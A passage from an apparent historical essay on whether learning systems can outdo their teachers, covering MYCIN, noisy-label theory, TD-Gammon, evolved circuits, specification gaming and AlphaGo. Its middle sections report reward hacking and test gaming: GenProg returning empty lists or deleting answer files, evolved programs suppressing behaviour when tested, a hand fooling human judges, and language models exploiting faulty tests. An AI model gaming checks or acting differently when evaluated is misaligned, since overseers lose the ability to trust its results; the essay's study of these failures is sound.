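| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
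| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

The five faculty specialists averaged 55.5%, and MYCIN scored highest overall. But across the ten cases, it beat the best specialist by only two ratings out of eighty. The researchers' statistical test showed that the ten prescribers were not all equally good, but the student's score alone would largely explain that result. The safest conclusion is that MYCIN was about as good as the Stanford specialists at this narrow task.

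The study also doesn't show whether MYCIN outperformed the doctors whose knowledge it used, because none of the eight people it was compared with had worked on the project. And since specialists did the marking, any treatment they disagreed with lost marks, even if it was right for reasons no specialist knew. In one case, MYCIN and four of the evaluators chose penicillin alone, but the other four evaluators wanted a second drug as well and marked MYCIN's choice unacceptable.

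Even a draw needs explaining if the program had only what doctors had told it. Yu and colleagues pointed out that its rules combined specialists' experience with published cases and hundreds of hospital records, and so covered meningitis more fully than most physicians could. Some of the advice was newer than anything in the textbooks. The program was also systematic. Doctors have a maxim that one has to think of a disease to recognise it, and a rare disease stays in the program once somebody has entered it. The human prescribers missed a treatable organism seven times. Five of those failures were in the one case of tuberculous meningitis, where a subtle clue was the patient's week of headache and other neurological symptoms before admission.

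A program can outperform the specialist whose knowledge it copies by avoiding his lapses. Suppose a specialist knows the right treatment for 90 patients out of 100, but overlooks something in one case out of ten because he is tired or busy. He treats 81 patients correctly, while a program with the same knowledge and no lapses treats 90 correctly. Lovelace had expected the same kind of improvement when she wrote that the Analytical Engine would remove the astronomers' errors of working. But the program in the example will still treat the other ten patients wrongly, because it copies the specialist's false beliefs about them.

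### Learning from a teacher who makes mistakes

The same distinction matters for programs that learn from examples, and mathematicians have made it precise. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, studied learning from examples whose labels are sometimes wrong. They imagined a customs official who is learning to recognise smugglers by sight. Each traveller is an example, and a search of his luggage provides the label. The official has N candidate rules, one of which is right. He wants a rule that is wrong about at most a fraction ε of travellers, and he accepts a small probability δ of getting a worse one.

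If every search is accurate, he can throw out each rule as soon as one traveller contradicts it. A rule that is wrong more often than ε will survive m travellers with a probability of at most (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). There are fewer than N bad rules, so he needs at most

m = (1/ε) ln(N/δ)

travellers to bring the chance that any of them survives below δ. For ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.02, the values in the paper, and a thousand rules, that is 55 travellers. A million rules would take only 89.

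This method collapses if the searches are unreliable, because one smuggler with a well-hidden packet is enough to eliminate the right rule. Angluin and Laird therefore have the learner choose the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. Suppose each label is wrong with probability η, independently of everything else. A rule whose true error rate is d disagrees with a label either when the rule is wrong and the label is right, or when the rule is right and the label is wrong. The total rate of disagreement is

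d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η)

The right rule has d = 0, so it disagrees with the labels at the rate η. If η is below one half, every other rule disagrees more often. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) describes this as noise preserving the expected ordering of the rules. With enough examples, the right rule will disagree with the fewest labels, even if it contradicts four out of ten.

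Learning from noisy labels takes more examples. If a fraction η of the labels are wrong, the gap between the right rule and a bad one shrinks from d to d(1 − 2η). Chance fluctuations in a proportion shrink only with the square root of the number of examples, so a gap one fifth as wide needs 25 times as many. The number of examples therefore grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2η)², which is 1.6 when 10% of the labels are wrong, 25 at 40% and 2,500 at 49%. The exact figures depend on constants that this formula leaves out. At 50% the labels are no better than coin tosses, and no number of examples is enough. *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) proves a lower bound with the same factor, so a better method can't avoid this increase, even with a quantum computer.

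The learner does not have to know η in advance. The right rule's rate of disagreement is η, so the lowest rate among all the candidates is an estimate of it. Angluin and Laird proved that finding the rule with the lowest rate is intractable in general, even for very simple rules such as "a smuggler has all of these features", though they found a shortcut for an important class of formulas. So the learner may not have time to find a good rule even when the examples contain enough information to identify one.

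When the search is feasible, the competence claim fails. An official whose colleagues get 40% of their searches wrong can still learn, from their results alone, a rule that misjudges 1% of travellers.

### Why more data does not cure a shared mistake

That argument depends on the errors being independent of the case. Angluin and Laird gave a small counterexample, which can be put in medical terms. Suppose there are two kinds of tumour, both malignant. The rare kind makes up 10% of cases, and the doctors who label the scans call it benign 60% of the time. They mislabel the common kind 48% of the time. Their average error rate is 49.2%, just under half, but a larger sample would not correct the errors on the rare kind, because most of its labels would still be wrong.

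The true rule, that both kinds are malignant, conflicts with 49.2% of the labels, while the false rule, that only the common kind is malignant, conflicts with 47.2% (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.48). The learner adopts the false rule because it fits more of the labels, and so gets every rare tumour wrong. A million more scans would make this outcome more certain.

With enough examples, a learner will find the right rule if that rule is among its candidates and the labels are right more often than not on each kind of case. Each departure from the rule then adds disagreements with the labels. If the labellers mostly get some kind of case wrong, the learner learns their mistake, however accurate they are on average. Detecting the mistake requires evidence from outside the labels, such as a biopsy.

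Deliberate tampering is more harmful than random noise. In the model of malicious errors that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced in 1985, an adversary controls a fraction of the examples and can replace each of them with whatever does the most damage. Angluin and Laird cite a result that, for a very wide range of problems, no learner can get its error rate below the fraction the adversary controls. A learner can still reach 99% accuracy when random noise spoils 40% of the labels, but not when an adversary controls just 1% of the examples.

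### Combining weak learners

A learner may also use good labels badly. In the late 1980s Michael Kearns and Valiant asked whether a method only slightly better than guessing could be made as accurate as desired. Robert Schapire showed a year later that it could, according to Hsu's *Boosting* (2020), and published the proof in 1990 as *The Strength of Weak Learnability*.

His construction runs the weak method three times. The first run uses ordinary examples and produces a rule that is wrong, say, 40% of the time. The second run uses a selection of examples on which the first rule is right exactly half the time, so the method can do better than guessing only by finding something the first rule missed. The third run uses only the examples on which the first two rules disagree. The three rules then vote. If each is wrong with probability β on its own selection, the vote is wrong with probability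 at most 3β² − 2β³, which reduces an error of 40% to about 35%. Repeating the procedure, with each vote treated as a single rule, brings the error below 0.3% after six rounds.

A system can therefore be far better than any of its parts, but it doesn't follow that it can be better than its labels, because the theorem assumes that the labels are correct. It also assumes that the weak method beats guessing on every selection of examples it is given. With bad labels, the later runs would concentrate on examples where the earlier rules disagreed with the labels, many of which would be mislabelled.

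### Can computation add information?

Bigelow's complaint about Ashby's chess machine, that randomness adds no information, has a more general relative. A computer only transforms the data people give it, the argument goes, and transforming data cannot add information. There is a real theorem behind this, the *data-processing inequality*. If W is some fact about the world, X is the data people collected about it, and Y is anything a computer produces from X alone, then

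I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

where I, the *mutual information*, is the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. Suppose a patient is as likely to have a disease as not, and a test for it is right 90% of the time. The result supplies about 0.53 of the one bit needed to settle the question. No program, however ingenious, can get 0.54 out of it.

The inequality does mean that a machine cannot discover a fact that left no trace in its data, which is why Babbage's engine could not have recovered the figures its operator meant to enter. But X in the formula is all the data together. A label that is wrong 40% of the time carries only about 0.03 bits, but a few thousand independent ones can together carry far more, and the theorem allows a learner to use all of it. A program can therefore become more accurate than any of its sources without breaking any law of information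 theory.

Games raise a different problem for the argument. Mutual information measures uncertainty about things that could have been otherwise, and once the rules of a game are fixed, the best move could not have been otherwise. Similarly, anyone who has read the number 8,051 has complete information, in the sense the inequality measures, about its prime factors, but most people still need a minute or two to find that they are 83 and 97. The rules of checkers determine the best move in the same way. Minimax would find it by searching the whole tree, but with 10⁴⁰ choices of moves nobody can do that, so the best move remains unknown. A machine that finds it has gained skill by calculation, without any new information about the world.

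Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, have tried to build a theory that takes this into account. They argue that the standard measures give odd answers because they assume an observer with unlimited computing power. To such an observer a game-playing network with megabytes of learned weights contains almost nothing, since he could reproduce it from the rules and a short training program. For an observer with limited time T, they look for the program P that gives the shortest total description of the data X:

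|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the average number of bits needed to describe the data once the observer has the program. They call the length of the best program the *epiplexity* of the data. It measures the structure that an observer with that much time can extract. They treat the second term as randomness.

One of their experiments used cellular automata, rows of cells that switch on and off according to a fixed rule about their neighbours. They ran three rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. The models quickly learned everything about rule 15, which produces a simple repeating pattern. They made no progress on rule 30, whose output was effectively noise for them. They kept improving on rule 54 throughout training, because it produces moving patterns that can be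 learned and used as shortcuts. All three rules are about equally short and took the same amount of computing to run. So computation can create something worth learning for an observer who can't simply redo it, but it can just as easily create noise.

In another experiment relevant to imitation, Finzi and colleagues generated sequences of eight symbols from a random table giving the probability that each symbol follows another. They showed a model the table with some entries removed, followed by the sequence. To predict well, the model had to estimate the missing entries from the sequence so far, and it learned to do so. The program that generated the sequences had never estimated anything, because it had the full table. They compare this to a detective story, whose author can decide who did it before writing, while a reader must work it out from the clues to predict the name on the last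 page. A good imitator may therefore need an ability that its source did not use. The example is artificial, though, and they warn that high epiplexity does not guarantee that what a model learns will be useful for any given task.

### No free lunch

The *no-free-lunch theorems*, which David Wolpert and later Wolpert and William Macready published in the 1990s, look like a more serious obstacle. In the version for learning, all methods, including guessing, do equally well on cases outside the training data when their performance is averaged over every possible way the world could assign labels.

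A small example illustrates the proof. Suppose each case has three yes-or-no features, giving eight possible cases, and a learner has seen the correct labels for six. There are four ways to label the other two. If all four are equally likely, any prediction gets one of the two labels right on average. The six known labels don't help, because they are compatible with every combination of the missing two. The version for search is similar. Averaged over all possible scoring functions, no way of choosing the next candidate is better than any other, as long as none tries the same candidate twice.

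These theorems do rule out a universal learner that succeeds without assuming anything. Somebody has to supply an assumption, for example that similar cases tend to have similar labels, and the learner will fail if the assumption doesn't suit the problem. The competence claim therefore has some truth in it, since designers do put something into every learning system. But they can supply such an assumption without being skilled at the task, just as someone who plays backgammon very badly can still believe that similar positions have similar prospects.

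The average also covers every possible way to label the cases. With twenty yes-or-no features there are about a million possible cases, and so about 2^1,000,000 ways to label them. Programs of 1,000 bits or less can produce fewer than 2^1,001 of these. Almost all the rest have no pattern that anybody could use, whereas the problems people want solved usually have one. If the world were patternless, human experts would do no better than guess either. The theorems apply to every learner, so they give the designer no advantage over the machine.

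### Neurogammon and TD-Gammon

Gerald Tesauro, a researcher at IBM, built backgammon programs that learned from experts and others that learned from results. Comparing them is an unusually good way to see how much a real program gains by learning from results instead of from experts. He describes both kinds in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995).

Backgammon players roll dice and race their pieces round a board, and can send back an opponent's piece if it stands alone. There are 21 possible rolls and about twenty legal ways to play each, so every turn multiplies the possibilities by several hundred. Looking ahead therefore takes a lot of computation, and a program has to rely mostly on judging positions. This makes backgammon a better test than checkers of whether a program can learn judgement, since much of the strength of Samuel's checkers program may have come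 from calculation.

Tesauro's first program, Neurogammon, was a neural network that learned by imitating recorded games between experts. Its inputs were the position of every piece and hand-made features that summarised expert ideas, such as the strength of a blockade. It reached a strong intermediate level and beat other programs to win the backgammon event at the 1989 Computer Olympiad.

TD-Gammon learned by self-play. Its network estimated each side's chances of winning from a given position, either normally or with a *gammon*, which counts double. The program scored the position that each legal move would lead to and chose the move with the best result. Its weights started out random, so its early play was random too, and those games could last thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 between people.

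After each move the program adjusted its weights by a formula known as *temporal-difference learning*, or TD(λ):

w_{t+1} − w_t = α (Y_{t+1} − Y_t) Σ_{k=1}^{t} λ^{t−k} ∇_w Y_k

Here Y_t is the estimate at step t, α is a small number that sets the size of the adjustment, and ∇_w Y_k is the direction in which to change the weights to raise the estimate at step k. The difference Y_{t+1} − Y_t serves the same purpose as Samuel's delta, but the formula also corrects the estimates for still earlier positions, by smaller amounts. With λ at 0.7, for example, the position one step back gets 0.7 of the correction and the one before that gets 0.49.

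Samuel had fixed the piece advantage by hand to keep his program's scores from becoming consistent with one another but meaningless. Tesauro's program had a better check, the actual result of each game, which came from the rules and the dice rather than from Tesauro's opinions about backgammon. At the end of a game, this result replaced Y_{t+1}, so the last estimate moved towards it. Over many games, the correction spread back to the opening.

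In the first experiments, the network's only input was the positions of the pieces. Within a few thousand games it had learned to hit exposed pieces and protect its own, and after tens of thousands it had learned more sophisticated concepts. The best of these networks, which had 40 hidden units (the units between input and output), was about as good as Neurogammon after 200,000 games. Some of its weights had formed patterns that roughly matched features a human engineer might have designed, which Samuel had never got his program to do.

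So self-play from scratch only matched imitation with hand-made features. When Tesauro gave the self-play network the same features, it became far stronger than Neurogammon and every other program. This is the fairest comparison of self-play with imitation, and self-play clearly won. But the winning program still used expert ideas about what to look at, and it had played far more games than any collection of expert records could supply. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from learning from results and how much came from the number of games.

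Tesauro also thought that backgammon suited the method. The dice forced the program into varied positions, so it couldn't settle into a narrow style that worked only against itself, and they helped ensure that even random games eventually ended. The chance of winning also changes fairly smoothly between similar positions, which is the kind of property a neural network needs. Pollack and Blair, in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, later trained a competitive player without temporal-difference learning. They started with a network whose weights were all zero and improved it by simple hill-climbing, judging each challenger by its results in games. Their result suggests that the game and the self-play deserve at least some of the credit that people gave to Tesauro's formula.

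### The matches and the opening moves

Late in 1991, version 1.0 of TD-Gammon played 51 games against three top players, Bill Robertie, Paul Magriel and Malcolm Davis, and lost by 13 points, or about a quarter of a point per game. Version 2.0, which had trained longer and looked a little further ahead, lost by 7 points over 38 exhibition games at the 1992 World Cup. Version 2.1 then played 40 games against Robertie, a former world champion. He trailed until the last game and won the session by one point.

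TD-Gammon therefore narrowly lost all three of these series to the best humans, though it easily met the lower standard of outplaying the program that imitated experts. Short backgammon matches are poor evidence of skill either way, because the dice matter so much. According to Chessprogramming, Hans Berliner's program BKG beat the reigning world champion 7–1 in 1979, and Berliner credited the win largely to luck. Robertie later estimated that BKG would have lost 0.3 to 0.4 points a game against world-class players.

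The experts who studied TD-Gammon's moves were more impressed than one would expect from its scores. Kit Woolsey, then one of the highest-rated players in the world, analysed dozens of its games and wrote that "its positional judgment is far better than mine", although he could still beat it on some technical points where exact calculation matters. The usual complaint about game programs was the reverse, that they calculated well without understanding the game.

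TD-Gammon's clearest effect was on the opening. For thirty years, nearly every expert who opened with a roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 had used the 1 to move a piece from the 6 point to the 5 point, which is called *slotting*. This leaves the piece exposed, but if the opponent misses it, the player can quickly build a strong position. TD-Gammon instead chose *splitting*, which uses the 1 to separate the two rearmost pieces by moving one from the 24 point to the 23. In 1992 Robertie published an analysis in which the program had played out both choices many times with different dice rolls, and splitting did better. A few top players tried it and won notable tournaments, and others followed. By 1995 slotting had virtually disappeared from tournament play.

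A program trained to imitate the experts of 1990 could hardly have found this, because almost all of them slotted. In Angluin and Laird's terms, most of the labels for these rolls were wrong, and more expert games would only have made the network more likely to slot. TD-Gammon had no expert games to copy, and whenever it lost a game because of slotting, the result counted against the move.

Tesauro granted that TD-Gammon's imperfect play could in theory distort the play-outs used to judge its own moves, but reported that in practice experts had found play-outs reliable for most positions, even when a mediocre program did them. Tournament results gave some independent support for the opening, but could not for another of his examples, a roll of 4-4 that Joe Sylvester, the highest-rated player in the world, had played in the final of the 1988 World Cup. Three world-class commentators approved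 of his move. TD-Gammon's play-outs favoured a different one by nearly a tenth of a point, and no strong player seems to have considered it. Most experts accepted that the program's move was better, although their only evidence came from the program.

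## Evolved designs and programs that exploit their scoring rules, 1994–2022

Backgammon experts could study TD-Gammon's moves and decide whether to copy them. During the 1990s, other researchers had computers design circuits, robots and programs by random variation followed by selection, a method much closer to the one Ashby had proposed for chess. Some of the results worked for reasons nobody could explain. Others scored well only because the scoring rule did not quite measure what the researchers wanted.

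An *evolutionary algorithm* starts with a set of candidate designs, usually random. It tests each candidate and gives it a score, called its *fitness*. The highest-scoring candidates get the most offspring, which are copies with small random changes or mixtures of two parents. The offspring form the next generation.

This can be much faster than the blind trial that made Ashby's scheme impractical, but only if the score rewards partial success. Suppose a device has twenty switches and works only when all of them are set correctly. Trying settings at random takes about a million attempts on average. A search that flips one switch at random and keeps each improvement needs about sixty attempts if the score counts the correct switches, but about a million if it records only whether the device works.

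### Thompson's tone detector

Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex applied this method to a real chip, a *field-programmable gate array* (FPGA), which is a grid of simple logic cells that software can rewire. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes the task, which was to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting five volts for one and zero for the other. This would be trivial for an engineer with a clock, but Thompson provided no clock and no components outside the chip. Each cell responds within a few nanoseconds, and one cycle of either tone lasts around five orders of magnitude longer. Many people thought a hundred such cells could not do it.

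A string of 1,800 bits specified the wiring and function of the hundred cells, which allowed about 10⁵⁴² different circuits. Thompson's algorithm tried fifty per generation for 5,000 generations, so it tested about 250,000. For each test, it loaded the circuit onto the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and totalled the output voltage over each burst. The score was

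fitness = (1/10) |k₁ Σ(totals for 1 kHz) − k₂ Σ(totals for 10 kHz)|

so a circuit did well if its average output differed between the tones.

Thompson had to tune even this simple score. His earlier experiments, which checked only whether the output was above or below a threshold, failed because small improvements did not raise the score. He also had to choose the constants k₁ and k₂ so that a circuit that just passed its input through would score zero. When both were set to 1, small electrical side effects gave these useless circuits some credit, and the search got stuck on them.

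The best circuit in the first generation produced five volts whatever the input. By generation 220, the best one mostly copied its input. The last visible faults disappeared around generation 4,100. The run took two to three weeks, during which Thompson worked on a different project.

He then tested which parts of the circuit mattered by fixing cells at constant values, one after another, and keeping each change that did no harm. Only 32 cells mattered. Some of those had no connected path to the output, yet fixing one of them severely degraded the circuit. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling. Designers normally prevent or ignore such effects, because they would otherwise need equations for every piece of metal and silicon on the chip. The algorithm had no such equations either, but it tested real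 circuits, so it could keep any physical effect that raised the score.

Further tests showed that the circuit was completely static during the high pulse of each input cycle, yet responded correctly to the pulse's length within 200 nanoseconds of its end. The unconnected cells seemed to matter because they slightly altered the timing of nearby signals. Nobody established what physical effect in the chip registered the pulse's length.

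### A circuit fitted to one chip

The circuit also depended on the conditions in which it had evolved. It worked perfectly over the range of temperatures the chip's case had been at during evolution, about 31 °C give or take five degrees. When Thompson heated the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows, the output occasionally went to the wrong voltage for a moment. When he loaded the same design onto a different part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another member of the final population scored within 0.1% of perfect in the new position, and a hundred more generations there restored perfect performance. When he moved the new population back to the old position, its best member did worse. The original design also did worse on another chip of the same model.

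Some retellings exaggerate this fragility. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, write that the circuit worked only at the lab's specific temperature conditions, but Thompson's measurements show that its performance fell only slightly outside a ten-degree range. Thompson's concern about differences between chips was well founded, however. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, loaded one hand-made oscillator onto four modern chips of the same model, and it ran at 9.37 to 9.91 MHz, a 6% spread that is large enough to affect a circuit that relies on precise delays.

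Whitley and colleagues say the long gap in such experiments arose mainly because the manufacturer discontinued Thompson's chip and newer chips had secret configuration formats. After hobbyists and engineers worked out one of those formats, *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) reported a new evolved tone detector on a current chip, so the original result was not peculiar to one piece of 1990s hardware.

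Thompson could not have designed the circuit himself and could not fully explain it, but it is less clear that it beat human engineers. He thought it reasonable to claim that it used much less silicon than a human designer would need for the same problem, but added that such claims are "always open to attack from genius designers." No engineer competed under the same restrictions, and one who was allowed a clock would have produced something more dependable. The circuit was unreliable because its score did not depend on whether it worked on other chips or in a hot room. Thompson proposed testing each candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that the score would include this requirement.

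### Tall creatures and empty lists

The score in Thompson's experiment left something out but still rewarded roughly the right thing. Other researchers' scores have been further from what they wanted. Lehman and colleagues asked people on mailing lists for stories of surprising results from evolutionary algorithms and published 32 of them.

In 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of jointed blocks. He wanted them to walk, and scored them on their average speed over ten seconds. The creatures became tall and rigid and fell over, because a tall body moves quickly as it falls. Sims had to let each creature settle before he started scoring it.

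Peter Krcah later bred creatures to jump and found that fixing a scoring rule once may not be enough. He first scored them on the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some became tall towers that never moved. He then scored them on how high their initially lowest block rose above the ground. Some creatures evolved a heavy head on a long thin pole. They toppled head first and swung the foot of the pole into the air, which counted as a nearly tenfold improvement in their jumps.

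GenProg, a program that repairs other programs by evolving changes to them, produced similar results when its score was the number of tests a repaired program passed. Researchers gave it a faulty sorting program and tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which is never out of order. In another experiment, the score was based on comparing a program's output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate program deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave every candidate full marks. Language models have since exploited faulty software tests in similar ways.

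Evolved programs can also exploit tests conducted separately from the environment where they will run. Charles Ofria, who studied self-copying programs, wanted to stop them evolving to copy themselves faster. After each mutation, he measured the mutant's copying rate in an isolated test and deleted the mutant if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates rose anyway. He had used the same inputs in every test, and programs had evolved to stop copying when those inputs appeared. When he varied the inputs, some programs survived by using their faster method only part of the time, so they sometimes passed. Deleting programs that copied fast during the test left variation only in how programs behaved elsewhere, so this could happen without any intention to deceive.

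### Specification gaming

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines its title term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. When the objective is a reward used in training, researchers also call this behaviour *reward hacking*. In one example, a simulated robot arm was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm earned it by turning the block upside down.

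The standard example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent the company trained by reinforcement learning on the boat-racing video game *CoastRunners*. Most people would say the aim is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed the points would reflect the aim and used them as the reward.

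The trained boat circled in a lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored 20% more on average than human players, and more than was possible by finishing the course normally.

The points were a form of *reward shaping*, in which a designer gives small rewards on the way to a goal because the goal itself is too distant to learn from. Shaping is safer when it rewards progress and deducts the same amount for losing it. Suppose a boat earns ten points for each buoy it passes in the right direction and loses ten for passing one backwards. The boat then gains no net points from any path that returns to its starting point without completing a lap. In *CoastRunners*, a boat could gain points by circling because the targets gave points repeatedly and the game never deducted any.

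OpenAI suggested that an agent trained to imitate people would race properly, because nearly all people try to finish. This would fix the objective, but the agent would get its skill from human players and so be somewhat less likely to outplay them. The company also proposed having people judge the agent's behaviour. But Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated hand that was rewarded when people judged that it was grasping an object. It learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it appeared to be grasping the object.

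By 2020 Krakovna's collection held around 60 examples, which she had assembled from other people's lists, including Lehman's, and from cases that readers sent in. Such a collection is useful for learning how scores can fail, but it can't show how often they do, because people don't submit experiments in which the score worked as intended. Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 stories, which they called a "greatest hits" collection, from 90 submissions that were already selected in this way. They say that a mismatch between the intended score and the actual one is probably the most common kind of surprise in their field, but this doesn't show how often surprises happen.

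### Hide-and-seek

In 2019 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported an experiment in which simulated agents both learned recognisable skills and exploited errors. Two teams played hide-and-seek among walls, with boxes and ramps they could move or lock in place. The seekers had to stand still at the start of each game while the hiders prepared. At each moment, the hiders earned +1 if all of them were out of the seekers' sight and −1 if any was visible, and the seekers earned the opposite. The reward did not depend directly on how either team used the boxes or ramps.

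At first the seekers chased the hiders. Then the hiders learned to shut themselves in by blocking the doorways with boxes. The seekers learned to use a ramp to climb over the wall, and the hiders responded by locking the ramps or taking them into the shelter before the seekers could move. Each improvement by one team gave the other a new problem, as happened between Samuel's Alpha and Beta.

The seekers next found a strategy that the researchers had not known their simulated world allowed. A seeker moved a box next to a locked ramp, climbed the ramp onto the box and rode the box to the shelter. This worked because an agent could push itself along even when it was not touching the ground, so an agent holding the box it stood on moved the box too. The hiders eventually learned to lock all the boxes first. In other versions of the game, hiders pushed ramps through the outer walls and out of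 play, and seekers launched themselves into the air by running a ramp into a wall at the right angle.

The reward reasonably captured the goal of hide-and-seek, so the error was in the simulated physics. Krakovna and colleagues count the training environment as part of the specification, which makes box-riding specification gaming in a broad sense. Box-riding also shows that a designer can state the goal correctly and still get behavior he would reject.

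The experiment is mixed evidence of the agents' competence. Children know how to barricade a door, and the agents needed hundreds of millions of games to get as far as they did. But they found ways to exploit the simulator that the researchers who built it hadn't known about.

### Whether abler agents exploit more

Krakovna and colleagues expected specification to matter more as algorithms improve, because a strong algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weak one would miss. Researchers in California tested this in 2022, using an Atari game and simulations of traffic, pandemic policy and blood-glucose control. For each, they wrote down the reward they wanted and some faulty substitutes. They trained agents on the substitutes and varied the agents' capability by changing the network size, the length of training, the precision of the agents' actions or the noise in their observations.

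More capable agents often scored higher on the faulty reward and lower on the true one. In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled some of the cars where a slip road joined a motorway. The true aim was short journeys, but the reward was high average speed. Small networks let the cars merge, while larger ones stopped a car on the slip road and kept the traffic behind it off the motorway. This can raise the average speed. For example, if merging slows ten cars to 60 km/h, but one car could instead stop on the slip road and never complete its journey while the other nine travel at 100, stopping it raises the average from 60 to 90.

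In some cases the true reward fell suddenly once the agents passed a certain level of ability, so results from weaker agents would have given little warning. The experiment shows that improving an agent can make its results worse when the objective is wrong, but it cannot show how common such faults are in practice, because the researchers wrote the faulty rewards themselves. They proposed detecting agents that exploit a faulty reward by comparing each new agent with a trusted one of moderate ability. But a much better agent would also behave differently from a mediocre one, as TD-Gammon's openings differed from the experts'.

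Joar Skalse and colleagues gave a formal definition of the problem in the same year. Let J(π) be the total true reward that a way of behaving, or *policy*, π earns on average, and let J̃(π) be what it earns under the substitute. The substitute is *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ for which

J̃(π′) > J̃(π) but J(π′) < J(π)

In other words, some change of behaviour looks like an improvement and is actually a loss.

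This test is strict, as a simplified boat race shows. Suppose a boat can divide its time between racing, circling and standing still, and only racing earns true reward, at 1 per minute. If the game awards 10 points a minute for racing and 12 for circling, full-time circling scores more than full-time racing but earns no true reward. If the game instead awards 1 point a minute for circling, the highest-scoring policy is to race all the time, as the designer wanted. But the reward is still hackable, because a boat that races 5% of the time and stands still for the rest scores 0.5 points a minute, while one that only circles scores 1 and never races. To fix this, the game would have to award exactly zero points for circling.

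Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem is general. If an agent can choose any policy, including ones that mix actions at random, a substitute reward is safe from hacking only if it ranks all policies as the true reward does, or gives them all the same score and is therefore useless for training. This is because a policy's average reward is a sum in which the reward for each action in each situation is multiplied by how often that action happens there. If two rewards differ in a way that affects how they rank policies, some change in behaviour will raise one sum and lower the other.

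The theorem guarantees that such a shift exists, but not that training will lead an agent to it or that the loss will be large. In the second version of the boat race, an agent that learned to get the most points would win races. A simplified reward can also be safe when the list of possible policies is limited. Designers therefore can't assume that every increase in score is a real improvement, but an imperfect score may still lead to good behaviour.

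### A bad objective and a capable search

A defender of "garbage in, garbage out" can point out that in nearly all these cases a bad objective went in and bad behaviour came out. The results of fixing the flaws support this. When Sims corrected his simulation, his creatures evolved movements that obeyed the laws of physics, and when researchers tightened GenProg's tests, it produced working repairs. The search had optimised for whatever the score rewarded, as Samuel's program would have done in give-away checkers.

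These systems did find things their designers had not, as critics of the slogan reply, but that does not show that the systems were more competent. Any programmer could have written a function that returns an empty list, but the people who wrote GenProg's tests hadn't thought of it. The 20% margin in *CoastRunners* is also weaker evidence than it looks, since the human players were presumably trying to win a race. If they had been paid for points, they might have found the lagoon too. Lehman and colleagues warn against the opposite mistake of underrating such discoveries, because loopholes look obvious once explained.

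The defender is talking about the objective and the critic about how competently the system pursued it, so either can be right without the other. Krcah's motionless towers had a bad objective and showed almost no skill. A six-legged robot in Lehman's collection is the reverse case. Its designers wanted a wide range of gaits in case it was damaged, so they used an evolutionary algorithm to find the fastest gait for each combination of how much of the time each foot touched the ground. They assumed the robot could not walk without its feet ever touching the ground, but the algorithm found a gait in which it flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. The scoring rule was sound, but the designers had been wrong about what their robot could do.

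Both readings hold for an agent that researchers at the University of Freiburg trained to maximize its score in the Atari game *Q\*bert*. The agent completed the first level in a particular sequence that stopped the game from moving on to the next. The platforms blinked and the agent kept gaining points, so the counter, which only goes up to 99,999, rolled over repeatedly. The best score rose from around 24,000 to nearly a million. This is a worthless way to play *Q\*bert*, and it resulted from a flawed scoring rule. But people had been playing the game for points for decades, and the agent found a bug that even the original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know about.

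## Superhuman Go and its weaknesses, 2016–2025

The *Q\*bert* agent set its record because the score did not quite measure what people mean by playing well. In the board game Go, the program is trained to win, which is exactly what players want. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. Between 2015 and 2017, DeepMind, a London company owned by Google, built a series of Go programs that learned partly from human games and beat top professionals. In the same period it then built a stronger one that learned without any human games.

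### How AlphaGo chose a move

A Go player has about 250 legal moves per turn in a game of about 150 turns, compared with about 35 moves and 80 turns in chess. Samuel's approach of looking ahead and then scoring the position also needs a scoring formula, and nobody had a good one for Go. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how AlphaGo used neural networks to narrow down the moves and judge the positions.

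The team trained the first network to imitate human players, using 30 million positions from an online Go server. It correctly predicted the human's move in 57% of new positions, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier result. The second network started as a copy of the first and improved by playing against its own earlier versions. Training made moves from won games more likely and moves from lost games less likely. The second network then beat the first in more than 80% of games, with neither looking ahead at possible continuations.

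A third network, the *value network*, estimated who would win from a given position. When the team trained it on human games, it memorised the results, and its error was about twice as large on new games as on the games it was trained on. They fixed this by generating 30 million positions, each from a different game of self-play.

AlphaGo combined the networks by *Monte Carlo tree search*, which explores possible continuations one line at a time. In each position s along a line, it follows the move a with the highest value of

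Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

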